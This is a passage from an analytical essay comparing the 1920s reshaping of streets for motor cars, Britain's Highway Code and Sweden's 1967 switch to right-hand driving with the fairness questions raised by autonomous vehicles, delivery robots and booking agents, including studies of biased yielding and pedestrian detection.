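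In Los Angeles, a traffic commission dominated by motoring groups hired a Harvard doctoral student, Miller McClintock, to draft a traffic code, which took effect in January 1925. Pedestrians on downtown streets had to keep to crosswalks and obey signals. The local automobile club persuaded the city to delay enforcement while the club publicised the rules, and every radio station in the city broadcast talks about them. When enforcement began, police mostly blew whistles at offenders instead of fining them, so that onlookers would laugh. The code became a model for cities across the country.

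In return, the code let pedestrians stop oncoming cars by raising a hand where there was no signal. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that nobody was hurt doing this, because "no pedestrian believed" the cars would stop. As in the crossing game, a right of way was little use to anyone who doubted that the driver would respect it.

### What the change did to deaths and access

It is hard to say whether pushing pedestrians aside saved lives. Norton told 99% Invisible that motor vehicles were killing 17,000 to 18,000 Americans a year by 1923. His total for the decade averages more than 21,000 a year, so deaths must have kept rising as the campaigns spread. But driving also increased, and even more people might have died if pedestrians had kept walking in the road.

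The effect on access is clearer. By 1930 most people accepted, some grudgingly, that busy streets were for vehicles except at crosswalks. Plenty of pedestrians still crossed wherever they could, but this was now considered misbehavior. Children lost a place to play. Los Angeles voters approved public borrowing for tunnels so that children could get to school safely. The automobile club, which had proposed the tunnels, noted that they also sped up traffic.

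Other historians have told this story as one of consumer choice. Scott Bottles, for example, concluded from a study of Los Angeles that the public decided to favour cars over mass transit. Norton's account of the order of events is more persuasive, since people had to stop thinking of the street as shared space before anyone could rebuild it for fast traffic. But the Cincinnati vote fits his account less well, because although the motor interests spent heavily, a city full of pedestrians voted against slowing cars down. Norton also concedes that he can't prove that car advertising shaped the editorial line of the two most enthusiastic newspapers he discusses. His sources document the campaigners' intentions well, but they necessarily offer less evidence of what changed pedestrians' minds.

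### Britain writes down its manners

Britain had the same cars and a similar argument, but its law on pedestrians turned out differently. The historian Joe Moran explains in *Crossing the Road in Britain, 1931-1976* that the road had been the "king's highway", which everyone had the right to use and nobody could obstruct. By the late 1920s police chiefs were blaming pedestrians for their own deaths, while the new Pedestrians' Association was demanding safer roads.

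Parliament's compromise was the Highway Code. Section 45 of the *Road Traffic Act 1930* required the transport minister to write a code for everyone who used the roads, get both Houses of Parliament to approve it, and sell it for no more than a penny. Breaching the Code was not in itself a crime but could count as evidence in court, as is still true of the Code's advice today. The first edition was published on 14 April 1931. According to the government's press release *Highway Code celebrates 80 years on the road* (2011), Britain had 2.3 million motor vehicles in 1931, and more than 7,000 people died on its roads that year.

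The minister, Herbert Morrison, called it "a code of good manners". It was, in effect, an attempt to write conventions down without making them all law. It also gave pedestrians duties. They were not to "make a sudden dash into the carriageway" or stand in groups at blind corners.

Motoring interests were also involved. Tennant and colleagues point out that the Code's architect, Mervyn O'Gorman, was vice-chairman of the Royal Automobile Club, which advertised in the first edition. Morrison told Parliament in June 1930 that licensing authorities had for some years been giving each driver a booklet on the rules and courtesies of the road (Hansard, 1930). The National "Safety First" Association published that booklet. Moran notes that commercial motoring interests largely financed the association, which campaigned against the driving test and the return of the speed limit.

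We cannot isolate the Code's effect in the death figures, because the act that created the Code also abolished the speed limit. Parliament did not restore a limit until 1934, when it set one of 30 mph in built-up areas. Pedestrian deaths fell slightly, from 3,722 in 1930 to 3,529 in 1934, but some changes in that period tended to raise deaths and others to lower them.

Britain came close to a jaywalking law in 1939, when a House of Lords committee recommended making it an offence to step into the road heedlessly, but war broke out before anything came of it. British pedestrians may still legally cross most roads where they like. American cities could therefore have accommodated cars without criminalising careless walking.

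The courts still found ways to put the burden on pedestrians. In 1938 a judge refused compensation to a man knocked down on a pedestrian crossing because, moments earlier, he had stood on the pavement without looking as if he was about to cross. If an AV's software misjudges what a pedestrian means to do, a court could likewise be asked to deny the pedestrian compensation for failing to give an unwritten signal.

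### Sweden changes sides overnight

Jaywalking campaigns took street space from pedestrians and gave it to drivers. On 3 September 1967, Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right, which required everyone to make the same change at the same moment.

In a 1955 referendum, 83% of Swedish voters chose to keep driving on the left. Parliament decided to switch anyway in May 1963, by a majority of almost six to one. Sweden's neighbours drove on the right, and traffic across its borders was growing fast. Most Swedish cars also had the steering wheel on the left, which put the driver next to the kerb with a poor view for overtaking.

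In *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving*, David Baldwin, an American transport official, describes four years of preparation. The work involved about 800 traffic signals, about 220,000 road signs and 7,700 buses, whose doors were on the wrong side for driving on the right. Workers put up new signs early and covered them. They painted the new road markings in white beside the old yellow ones, and drivers were told to follow the yellow markings until the day of the change and the white ones from then on.

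The planners decided against letting people practise, so everyone would have to learn at once. In simulator tests, drivers who switched from driving on the left to the right and back again had made more mistakes than drivers who stayed on the left throughout.

The switch cost more than 600 million kronor, about $120 million at the time. Slightly more than half went to converting buses and other vehicles, and about 40% to roads and signals. Motorists, whose traffic the change was meant to serve, paid nearly all of it through a special vehicle tax. Delay had raised the cost from an estimated 16 million kronor in 1943, when there was far less to convert.

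At 4.50 that Sunday morning, anyone on the road had to stop, move carefully to the right-hand side and stop again. At 5.00 they could drive on. By then each household had received a 32-page pamphlet, available in nine languages, and a song about keeping right had reached number five in the charts, according to Popular Science. The pamphlets and the song informed drivers and also let each of them know that all the others knew, which is the common knowledge that Lewis's definition of convention requires. Because the hour was fixed, nobody had to go first, and Sweden avoided the problem of the tipping share.

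After the change, a survey found that the average driver had driven on the left by mistake at least once, and in late October about twice as many pedestrians looked the wrong way first as before. But Sweden had made such mistakes less dangerous by cutting the urban speed limit from 50 to 40 km/h, and nearly 150,000 volunteers stood at busy crossings to remind pedestrians where to look. Christina Rudin-Brown, an expert on road behaviour, told Popular Science that drivers also expected one another to make mistakes.

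In the first two months, fatal accidents were well below the usual rate for the season, while the total number of accidents was about average. Injuries to people on bicycles and mopeds were higher than usual in the first few weeks. The annual death figures come from Trafikanalys' *Vägtrafikskador 2014* (2015), an official statistical report.

| Year | Deaths on Swedish roads |
|---|---|
| 1965 | 1,313 |
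| 1966 | 1,313 |
| 1967 (switch in September) | 1,077 |
| 1968 | 1,262 |
| 1969 | 1,275 |
| 1970 | 1,307 |

These figures suggest a short-lived gain, and the switch may not have caused all of it. Deaths fell by 236 in 1967, but only the last four months of the year came after the switch. At 1966's average rate, about 440 people would have died in those four months, so the switch would have had to cut deaths by more than half to explain the whole fall. Rules introduced in January 1967, which required pedestrians to obey signals and drivers to give way to people crossing on green, may also have contributed.

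Felix Roesel (2017), in *The causal effect of wrong-hand drive vehicles on road safety*, gives a more favourable assessment of Sweden's 1967 switch to driving on the right. He combined accident figures from other European countries to match Sweden's record after the switch, when all of them drove on the right, and then used the same combination to estimate what Sweden's earlier record would have been if it had already done so. He concludes that the switch reduced the risk of death, injury and accident by about 30%, and that an earlier switch would have saved more than 4,000 of the people who died on Swedish roads from 1953 to 1966.

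A 30% cut from the 1966 figure would have left about 920 deaths, but there were 1,262 in 1968. The estimate and the death counts can both be right if deaths would otherwise have risen steeply as traffic grew. Popular Science reports that deaths per car did keep falling. Roesel's estimate therefore depends on Sweden otherwise following the path of the comparison countries, and on the reduction coming from the switch rather than from the new rules and speed limits introduced with it. He told Popular Science that the switch was the more likely cause. Even so, the benefit came from matching the side of the road to cars that already had their steering wheels on the left, so a country without that mismatch couldn't expect it.

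The safest conclusion is that a whole country changed one of its most deeply learned conventions without a rise in deaths. That is impressive, but "keep right" fits on a sign and applies everywhere. The habits that cause problems for autonomous vehicles, such as how drivers settle who goes first at a narrow gap, can't be replaced by a similarly short rule that everyone could adopt at the same time.

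### Junctions that take reservations

The computer scientists Kurt Dresner and Peter Stone have proposed replacing traffic lights with a reservation system. An approaching AV sends a wireless request to a computer that manages the junction, giving its arrival time and intended direction. If the car's path would keep clear of every path already booked, the computer reserves the space for the time the car needs it. Otherwise the car slows down and sends another request. Cars from different directions could then pass through gaps in each other's traffic without stopping.

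The simplest version serves cars in the order their requests arrive. This resembles the convention at an American four-way stop, except that a machine decides who was first. Like any queue, it goes only by order of arrival, so a bus with 40 passengers counts the same as a car with one. Pedestrians can't send a request unless somebody builds a way for them to do it.

Human drivers are the main difficulty because they can't promise to cross at an exact moment on an exact line, so the computer has to keep extra space free for them. Dresner and Stone suggested giving human drivers a conventional green light from time to time. *Blue Phase* (2018) reports that Levin and Boyles later found that the extra space for human drivers caused significant delays. Reservations beat ordinary signals only when about 80% of vehicles were automated.

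Simple arithmetic suggests why the share has to be so high. Suppose that four cars reach a junction together and the tight timing works only if all four are AVs. If half of all cars are AVs, this happens about 6% of the time. The figure rises to 41% when the share is 80%, and to 81% when the share is 95%. A real system would get some benefit from partly automated groups, but a city would still have to install the equipment well before most of the gains arrived.

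Reservations may not be the best way to run a fully automated junction. *Simulation Comparisons of Vehicle-based and Phase-based Traffic Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) questions how well car-by-car control copes with heavy traffic, though it may reduce delays when traffic is light. Signals waste time at each change because drivers take a moment to stop and start. If a central computer adjusted each car's speed so that the car arrived on green, each change would waste less time, and the signals could alternate more quickly. Cities might then keep traffic lights, which pedestrians can also read.

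*Safe and Efficient Coexistence of Autonomous Vehicles with Human-Driven Traffic* (2025), a more recent paper on mixed traffic, describes traffic lights that store information about approaching vehicles and adjust the length of each phase to suit them. The model assumes that messages between cars and lights arrive without noticeable noise or delay. This is a reasonable starting assumption, but Waymo had trouble in the San Francisco blackout because so many cars sent messages at once that the messages arrived late. A junction that depends on messages needs a safe default for when they stop, and the drivers and pedestrians there need to know what that default is.

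### A fourth light

A different proposal would use AVs to lead other traffic. An AV at the front of a line largely determines how the cars behind it move, so *Optimizing Signalized Intersections Performance under Conventional and Automated Vehicles Traffic* (2017) proposes planning the lead car's speed together with the timing of the lights.

Ali Hajbabaie and colleagues at North Carolina State University have taken the idea further by proposing a fourth light, provisionally white, in addition to the usual red, amber and green. It would come on when enough AVs were near the junction to organise the traffic among themselves. Human drivers would then go or stop when the car in front did. When there were too few AVs, the signal would return to the ordinary lights.

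The scheme would be less demanding for human drivers than a reservation system, but they would have to reverse a habit. Learner drivers find out early that following the car in front through a junction without checking the light can cause a crash, yet under a white light they would be required to follow it. Drivers would also need to know what to do if the car in front broke down, or if they were first in the queue and had no car to follow.

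In Sweden's simulator tests, drivers made more mistakes when they moved back and forth between two systems, which gives some reason for concern about white lights. Sweden avoided this problem by changing every road at once. White lights would presumably spread one junction at a time and come on only some of the time, so drivers would need both habits for years. The effect may not carry over, because choosing a side of the road is a different task from reading a signal, but a simulator test with human drivers would be a cheap way to check before any city bought the lights. Traffic simulations can't answer this question if their simulated drivers always understand what white means.

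### Reserved lanes and connected roads

Some road authorities are trying lanes reserved for automated or connected vehicles. Separate lanes remove many of the encounters in which conventions matter and let AVs follow one another closely without unsettling anyone.

Whether this is fair depends largely on timing. Suppose a busy road has three equally full lanes, and one becomes an AV lane when AVs are 10% of the traffic. The other 90% now has to fit into two lanes, so each carries 35% more traffic than before. Human drivers are worse off until AVs make up a third of the traffic. An authority that opens the lane earlier to attract AVs therefore makes traffic worse for everyone else, and if AV rides cost more than driving, the people left in the slower lanes will often be the poorer ones. Letting buses use the AV lane too would spread the benefit.

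AVs would still have to enter and leave a reserved lane, and the lane would sometimes close. Waymo's trouble on California freeways began with lane closures.

China has gone furthest in making the road part of the driving system. Its government backs a programme, with pilots in a number of cities, that links vehicles with roadside sensors and shared computing. A camera on a pole can detect a child behind a parked van before any car can, an advantage that a car could not gain by getting better at interpreting other road users' behaviour. The camera could also help warn human drivers.

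But safety then depends on equipment that somebody has to maintain on every street. A car that has learned to rely on the pole is less safe on a street without one, so richer districts could get safer AVs than poorer ones. A fault in a shared system can also mislead every car at once, like the correlated errors that stopped Waymo's fleet. To judge such a programme, a city would want to know how many injuries it prevents for the money compared with ordinary measures such as better crossings and lower speeds. Faster traffic in a pilot zone would not show whether the programme prevents injuries.

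### Tags for pedestrians

Other proposals would change what people do instead of changing roads. For example, some self-driving enthusiasts want pedestrians to carry radio tags. Tennant and colleagues object that the system may fail to detect someone without one.

Tags could still help as an extra precaution despite the objection. Suppose a car's cameras and other sensors miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and 5% of pedestrians have no working tag. If the two failures are unrelated and the car always detects a working tag, it would miss only one pedestrian in 20,000 with tags, and those without a working tag would be as safe as before.

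Tags create a problem if the company uses them as a reason to spend less on sensors. Suppose it fits cheaper ones that miss one person in 50. Overall the car still misses one pedestrian in 1,000, but the entire risk now falls on people without a working tag, who are 20 times as likely to be missed as they were before anybody had tags. They would include small children, visitors, people whose tag battery had died and people who didn't want to be tracked. A regulator could guard against this by testing AVs only with untagged pedestrians.

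Tags could also shift blame to pedestrians without any law requiring people to carry them. If a future Highway Code advised pedestrians to carry one, a company whose car hit an untagged person could use the missing tag to argue for lower damages. The 1938 judgement about the man on the kerb suggests how such an argument might go.

### How far the comparison with the motor car holds

The most obvious difference from the 1920s is that AVs can give way to pedestrians. Drivers took over the street then largely because people were afraid of them. An AV that reliably stops for pedestrians removes that fear, so Millard-Ball expects pedestrians to regain some use of the street.

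But this could revive the old motive for restricting pedestrians. Motordom organised when low speed limits threatened to make cars pointless in cities. If people step in front of AVs often enough to slow rides, AV companies will have a similar reason to ask for barriers, fines and campaigns against careless walking. Unlike the Automobile Club of Southern California, they would also have camera footage of every offender.

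History suggests that streets may be redesigned for AVs even if the machines can learn local conventions. The motorists of 1910 had normative competence, since they had grown up on those streets and knew that children played there. They drove fast because it suited them and nobody could stop them. How an AV uses its knowledge of local habits will likewise depend on what its maker gains by respecting them. Redesign can also be cheaper for the company when the public pays for the signs, lanes and sensors.

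Software makers can undo their changes. Cities spent decades building around the car, and children in 1930 couldn't get the street back by complaining. If a city finds that AVs edge forward too aggressively at crossings, it can demand an update within weeks. A reserved lane or a junction without lights can't be reversed this way, which is a reason to try changing the software before changing the road.

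Asking people first is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. The side with more money won Cincinnati's vote, and Sweden's parliament later did the opposite of what voters had chosen. Nearly two months after the switch, 57% of Swedes approved and 20% were opposed. Baldwin wondered whether they were merely accepting the inevitable, and the same may be true of Americans who had stopped walking in the road by 1930. Majority approval after people have got used to a change is therefore not good evidence that the change was fair.

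Sweden's treatment of the people affected is easier to defend than its treatment of the referendum. Motorists paid for the switch, the government lowered speeds while everyone was learning, and pedestrians kept their place on the street. It helped that hardly anyone had a lasting interest in driving on the left. Disputes over who yields at a crossing are closer to the jaywalking case, because one side's gain is the other's delay or danger, and preparation won't remove that conflict.

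Online services could copy parts of the Swedish method. A marketplace that wants agents to identify themselves could announce a date, run the old and new systems side by side until then, and switch every account together, so that no honest company loses by going first. Most software agents can change overnight without reverting to their old behavior, but their users and the small businesses they deal with can't. A gym might have to replace its booking system to accommodate other people's assistants, much as Swedish bus companies had to fit new doors, but it would have no special tax to pay for the change.

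## Studies of who bears the costs

Sweden charged motorists for a change that benefited them. But when machines enter a shared place, the burden can fall on people who never use the machines. Researchers can measure how long different people wait, how likely they are to be hurt, what they must pay, what they must learn, and what they gain, but an average across everyone hides the differences between people.

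Suppose human drivers in a city injure 80 people in cars and 20 pedestrians a year, and AVs driving the same distance would injure 20 people in cars and 30 pedestrians. Total injuries would halve, but the risk to pedestrians would rise by half. Cycling UK warns of this kind of outcome in *Automated Vehicles*, its response to a British legal review, because the charity expects AVs to find it easier at first to avoid other motor vehicles than people on foot or on bicycles.

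### Drivers who yield less to some pedestrians

An agent that learns a convention from people also learns who is treated badly under it. The best-studied example on roads is the courtesy of stopping for someone waiting to cross.

Goddard, Kahn and Adkins (2014) tested whether drivers in Portland, Oregon, yield equally to Black and white pedestrians, and published the experiment in a journal as *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks* (2015). Three Black and three white men in their twenties, of similar build and in identical clothes, took turns waiting on the kerb at a marked mid-block crossing. Oregon law requires drivers to stop only once a pedestrian has stepped into the crossing, so stopping for the men was a courtesy.

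Over 88 crossings, an average of 2.02 cars passed a Black man before one stopped, compared with 0.98 for a White man. Black men waited 9.8 seconds, 32% longer than the 7.4 seconds White men waited. The first driver stopped at similar rates for both groups (49% and 56%, not a significant difference), so most of the gap came from the cars behind. Two or more cars passed Black men in 45% of crossings, and White men in 22%. Goddard and colleagues suggest that drivers who see the car in front keep going take it as a sign that they may do the same.

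With only three men in each group, one man's manner at the kerb could have affected the result. *Racial Bias in Drivers' Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks* (Kahn, McMahon and colleagues, 2017) describes a larger experiment that included women, at another Portland junction. The researchers ran trials there before and after the city painted a crossing and put up signs.

| | Before marking | After marking |
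|---|---|---|
| Crossings in which any driver stopped | 18.8% | 96.8% |
| First driver stopped, White pedestrians | 3% | 59% |
| First driver stopped, Black pedestrians | 2% | 49% |
| Average wait, White men | 26.4 s | 7.8 s |
| Average wait, Black men | 28.0 s | 8.6 s |

After the crossing was painted, drivers stopped far more often for everyone, and a bias became visible that could hardly appear when they stopped for almost no one. The racial gap in first stops was only just significant, and waiting times did not differ significantly, so the 32% longer wait did not recur. The clearest difference was in where drivers stopped. They stayed behind the stop line for more than half of the White pedestrians but for only 29% of the Black men. Only one Black woman took part after the marking, so little can be concluded about Black women. In focus groups, Black residents of Portland also described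 drivers who failed to stop or who intruded on their space in the crossing.

Drivers of expensive cars yield less to pedestrians too. Coughenour, Abelar and colleagues (2020), in *Estimated Car Cost as a Predictor of Driver Yielding Behaviors for Pedestrians*, estimated the value of 461 cars that met a pedestrian at a mid-block crossing. Only 28% yielded, and the odds of yielding fell by 3% for every extra $1,000 of value. At that rate, if drivers of one car yield 28% of the time, drivers of a car worth $20,000 more would yield about 17% of the time. The study can't show whether money changes how people drive or whether some other difference between the drivers explains the result.

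None of these experiments measured injuries. Between 2000 and 2010, Black men in the United States died as pedestrians at more than twice the rate of White men, 3.93 versus 1.78 deaths per 100,000 a year. Longer waits might contribute to that gap by leading people to take risks, but this remains a hypothesis.

### How a machine could repeat the bias

Some driving systems learn by imitating human drivers. A developer records camera footage from the car and the driver's actions, then trains the system to predict the actions from the footage. If drivers stopped less often for Black pedestrians, skin colour helps predict stopping, and the system can learn to use it without anyone intending that.

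Imitation can even enlarge the bias if a system copies the majority's choice. Suppose it learns that drivers stop for 59% of White pedestrians and 49% of Black ones, as the first drivers did in Portland, and then always does what most drivers do. It will stop for every White pedestrian and no Black pedestrian. A real system would be less crude because it also considers speed and distance.

If the decision-making part of the system receives only a box labelled "pedestrian" with a position and a speed, it can't respond to skin colour directly. It could still learn that drivers yield less in certain districts, and so yield less to the people who live there. Training on data from customers' cars carries another risk, because owners of expensive cars may be over-represented among the drivers the system copies.

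The alternative is to program the car to stop for anyone waiting at a crossing. This would delay passengers somewhat, but it would remove an unfairness that studies have measured, which is a good argument against adapting to this particular convention.

In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four general-purpose language models for bias in yielding to pedestrians. They used photographs of real streets to produce 3,157 written scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross. They then made copies of each scene that differed only in a description of the pedestrian, and asked the models whether the car should stop.

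The results varied widely between models, though disability produced the most consistent bias across them. Qwen-3, a small open model, stopped in 92% of scenes that gave the pedestrian's gender as unclear or omitted it, but in 61% when the pedestrian was female. It stopped for only 10% of pedestrians described as paralysed. Llama 3.1 stopped at least 99.6% of the time for every disability category except "paralysed", where the rate was 95%. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, most differences were not significant.

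The title's claim that models can inherit drivers' biases goes further than this evidence supports. Goddard and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers yielded more often to a pedestrian carrying a cane, and in Kahn and colleagues' study the first driver stopped more often for women than for men. Qwen-3 showed the opposite biases on both disability and gender, so it probably didn't get them from human driving. The word "paralysed" may also have led models to assume the person wasn't going to move.

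These models were also unfit to drive. When Yoldas and colleagues showed photographs to models that process images, one chose to stop only about 1% of the time, even in scenes where it had judged that the pedestrian wanted to cross and the car needed to stop.

No published study seems to have repeated the Portland experiment with driverless cars, so it is unknown whether deployed AVs yield unequally. This would be fairly easy to test in a city where such cars pass every few minutes. Detecting a gap as large as 59% versus 49% would take roughly 400 encounters per group.

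### Whom the cameras miss

A driverless car can also treat people unequally by failing to detect some of them. The best-known figures come from *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which tested eight research detectors, programs that find pedestrians in images. The detectors missed children about 20 percentage points more often than adults, and people with dark skin 7.5 points more often than people with light skin. King's College London publicised the results in August 2023 in *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists*.

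The second finding did not hold in a later version of the paper, retitled *Bias Behind the Wheel*. In that version, the average gap by skin tone was 0.4 points and not statistically significant, but the gap by age remained.

| Pedestrians missed | Adults | Children | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 5.9% | 3.3% |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 5.2% | 3.8% |
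| ALFNet | 36.6% | 53.5% | 42.6% | 44.0% |
| Average of all eight | 23.8% | 43.9% | 30.2% | 29.7% |

Three of the detectors showed a significant gap by skin tone, and all three missed people with *light* skin more often. By day, the detectors missed women and men at the same rate, but at night they missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men.

Children are harder to detect partly because they take up less of the image. Faster R-CNN was among the most accurate of the eight detectors but still missed children five times as often as adults, a wider gap than ALFNet's in both relative and absolute terms.

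More recently, *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) examined how posture affects detection, using eight detectors and images of almost 195,000 pedestrians from 31 European cities. The detectors more often missed people who were seen from the side, had their legs together, or had their lower bodies hidden. Side views matter most for safety because someone crossing in front of a car usually appears side-on. In this study, the most accurate detector also had the smallest biases. The study didn't test age or skin tone, so it can't confirm or overturn the earlier results.

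There is less evidence on wheelchair users. Widely used driving datasets label pedestrians without recording whether they use a mobility aid, so a developer who relies on those labels can't check how often a system misses wheelchair users. In *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) filmed volunteers with wheelchairs, walkers and canes in a Montreal car park and trained seven detectors on the footage. The best detector scored 72 out of 100 on people wheeling themselves and 44 on pedestrians without an aid, on a measure of how well it found, located and labelled them. The detectors often confused cane users with other pedestrians, and none scored above 14 on cane users.

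That confusion isn't necessarily dangerous, since a car should brake for any pedestrian, but the car might underestimate how long someone with a cane needs to cross. The high score for wheelchairs is encouraging, but it comes from detectors with plenty of wheelchairs in their training data. The volunteers were graduate students who didn't use mobility aids, and the camera was on a four-metre pole, well above where a car's camera would be.

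Results from such tests may not fully apply to real AVs. Many AVs combine cameras with laser and radar sensors, which don't depend on street lighting, and they take many images of each person. GovTech's *Are driverless cars less effective at spotting kids and people of color?* quotes Jie Zhang, one of Li's co-authors, who says that carmakers keep their detection software secret but usually build on the same open-source systems, so "we can be quite sure" they have the same problems, but that is too confident given these differences.

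Repeated images reduce the danger but not necessarily the inequality. If a detector missed 44% of children and 24% of adults in each image, and the misses were independent, then after five images it would have missed 1.6% of children and 0.08% of adults every time. A child would then be about 20 times as likely as an adult to go unnoticed, up from 1.8 times in a single image. But the misses aren't independent, because a child hidden behind a parked car stays hidden from one image to the next. The detection gaps have therefore been measured in research software but only predicted for cars on the road.

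### Robots on the pavement

Delivery robots cause a similar problem on the pavement, where people normally step aside for one another. In *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think*, McClure (2026) complains that the robots too often don't understand the rules of the road or the pavement. ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026) describes a video by Becca Ostien, who found several of them blocking the way during a run.

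A runner can usually hop off the kerb to get around a robot. Suppose a pavement is 150 cm wide, a robot takes up 60 cm, and someone in a wheelchair needs 90 cm. The wheelchair user can just get past one robot. If another stops beside it, they have to turn back and find a dropped kerb, and the detour may take them into the road.

In 2019 Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user and doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh, reported that a delivery robot had blocked the dropped kerb she needed to leave a busy road as the lights changed. The university paused its trial of the robots. Her account shows that this harm has happened, but estimating its rate would require counting how often robots block dropped kerbs and measuring how far they travel.

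The same obstacle doesn't burden all disabled people equally. *Accessibility for Whom?* (2025) asked users of different mobility aids to judge photographs of pavements and their barriers. The survey excluded white canes as a main category because it relied on images, so it provides little evidence about blind people, who may have particular trouble with a quiet robot in a spot that was clear the day before.

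Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* (2026) reports that cities are exploring ways to use delivery robots' data and revenue to make pavements more accessible. Whether this is a fair exchange depends on where cities spend the money, because robots work where people order food and the worst pavements may be elsewhere.

Cities can redesign streets for disabled people directly. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) concerns traffic lights that detect people with restricted mobility. Such a light could give them longer to cross without requiring them to carry a tag, whether or not the waiting cars had drivers.

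Other burdens of redesign have so far only been predicted. Cycling UK fears that new laws will keep pedestrians and cyclists "out of the way" of autonomous vehicles, as laws did to American pedestrians after the motor car was introduced.

### People and businesses without agents

The burden of redesign online falls partly on small businesses. Suppose an interface for agents costs $6,000 a year to run. This adds 60 cents to the cost of each booking at a gym with 10,000 bookings a year, but less than a cent at a chain with a million. The gym could refuse to build one, but would then lose customers whose assistants book elsewhere. A shared supplier can spread the cost, but this makes many small businesses dependent on one company's terms.

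Customers without an agent may lose out as well. If 100 people want 20 places in a class and are all equally likely to get one, each has a 20% chance. If ten of them have agents that book within a second of opening time, those ten are certain of a place and the other 90 each have an 11% chance. Once 20 people have agents, nobody else gets in. The agents all follow the convention of first come, first served, which seemed fair when everyone was about equally fast.

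These examples illustrate the problem but don't measure it. The same problem arose with concert tickets, which touts used software to buy in bulk, and in 2016 the United States banned bypassing online ticket limits. A gym could draw lots among everyone who asks within the first hour, which would give all 100 people a 20% chance again. The Melbourne waiting list is a reported case of direct harm to one person, but it involved a security flaw, so it doesn't show how much people lose to agents that book legitimately.

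Agents can also reduce inequality. Someone who can't see a booking page well, or who is at work when booking opens, may gain more from an agent than a customer who could easily book alone. Who gains overall depends on who can afford an agent and whether the booking site allows agents.

### Fewer injuries and easier travel

The largest measured benefit is to people outside the car. Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities. The driverless cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. In this fleet, at least, people in cars have not benefited at the expense of everyone else, as Cycling UK feared they would. The figures cover only mild-weather cities that the company chose.

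A reduction this large could make children safer despite the detection gaps. Suppose adult and child pedestrians now face the same risk from human drivers. If an AV posed 8% of that risk to adults and twice as much to children, children would still be about 84% safer than with human drivers. The inequality would deserve fixing, but keeping the cars off the road until it was fixed would leave more children injured. If an AV were instead safer than human drivers for adults but more dangerous for children, keeping it off the road would prevent injuries to children. A draft British principle on risk to particular groups therefore has to specify whether a group's risk is compared with its risk from human drivers or with the risk to other groups.

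Part of the benefit comes from AVs not adapting to human drivers' habits, such as speeding. A pedestrian hit by a vehicle has an average risk of severe injury of 50% at 31 mph and 75% at 39 mph, according to AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety figures cited by the University of Nevada, Las Vegas. An AV that matched drivers doing 39 mph in a 30 mph zone would save its passengers a little time and put most of the added danger on people outside. Tennant and colleagues note that digital rules could also enforce a minimum passing distance, which would help cyclists.

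People who can't drive could gain mobility from driverless taxis. A blind passenger can ride alone, with no driver to refuse the guide dog. But someone who travels in a wheelchair needs a vehicle with a ramp and a way to secure the chair without a driver's help. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem with a system that recognises what kind of wheelchair a passenger has. The system did well on clear images of real wheelchairs but worse on strongly blurred ones. The total number of driverless rides doesn't show how many went to people who had no other way to travel.

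### Groups the studies leave out

The pedestrians in both Portland experiments were Black or White and no older than 30. Neither experiment included Hispanic men, who died as pedestrians at nearly the same rate as Black men in the decade to 2010. The experiments also left out children, older people and wheelchair users, who are worst affected when a driver doesn't stop.

The yielding and detection studies did not include cyclists, although cyclists share the road with cars for whole journeys. Cycling UK says that cyclists now rely on eye contact and hand signals, and that they will need an equivalent before they can mix safely with driverless vehicles.

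Combinations of characteristics get even less attention. The detector tests report results for children and for night-time, but the figure for children at night is based on only about 70 children. The detectors missed 63% of them, compared with 38% of adults. AV companies could test their own systems on far more people, since their cars film thousands of pedestrians every day. A regulator could ask them to publish miss rates for children, wheelchair users and cyclists alongside the total number of crashes.

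## Surveys, consultations and draft rules

In 2018 the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which recommend changes to the law, began asking people about questions such as whether a self-driving car may drive onto the pavement to let an ambulance through. A company can test how often its cars fail to detect a cyclist, but it can't settle these questions by testing because people disagree about what the car should do.

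The Law Commissions' consultation paper, *Automated Vehicles* (2018), asked three sample questions about whether an AV may ever mount the pavement, exceed the speed limit by the margin that police usually tolerate, or edge through pedestrians who are blocking its way. The paper as a whole drew 178 responses, including from developers, lawyers, insurers, road user groups and individuals. The Commissions' *Analysis of Responses* (2019) reports how the responses were split.

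| What the AV would do | People or groups answering | Would allow it, at least sometimes |
|---|---|---|
| Mount the pavement to let an emergency vehicle pass | 124 | 70 (56%) |
| Mount the pavement to avoid a collision | 124 | 64 (52%) |
| Mount the pavement to keep traffic moving | 124 | 46 (37%) |
| Exceed the speed limit within police tolerances | 123 | about half |
| Edge through pedestrians | 125 | about 30 (24%) |

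### Pavements, speed limits and crowds

Britain already tolerates some driving on pavements. The Road Traffic Act 1988 forbids it but excuses drivers who do so to save life, put out a fire or meet a similar emergency. An English act of 1835 has no such exception, but prosecutors don't charge drivers who act reasonably. If a child runs out too suddenly for a driver to brake in time, swerving onto an apparently empty pavement breaks the 1835 act, but failing to swerve might be careless driving.

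Most of those who would let an AV mount the pavement wanted it to have the same options as a human driver. Among opponents, Transport Systems Catapult, a research agency, expected swerving onto the pavement to be the best choice only extremely rarely on 30 mph streets, and warned that the car's sensors might miss people coming out of gardens. Some developers thought an AV should only ever brake, and one person compared it to a tram, which nobody expects to leave its rails. The case for mounting the pavement to let an ambulance pass is better, because the car can do it at walking pace. But a respondent to a small poll by Disability Equality Scotland pointed out that deaf people might not know an emergency vehicle was nearby, and 80% of those polled did not want AVs ever to mount the pavement.

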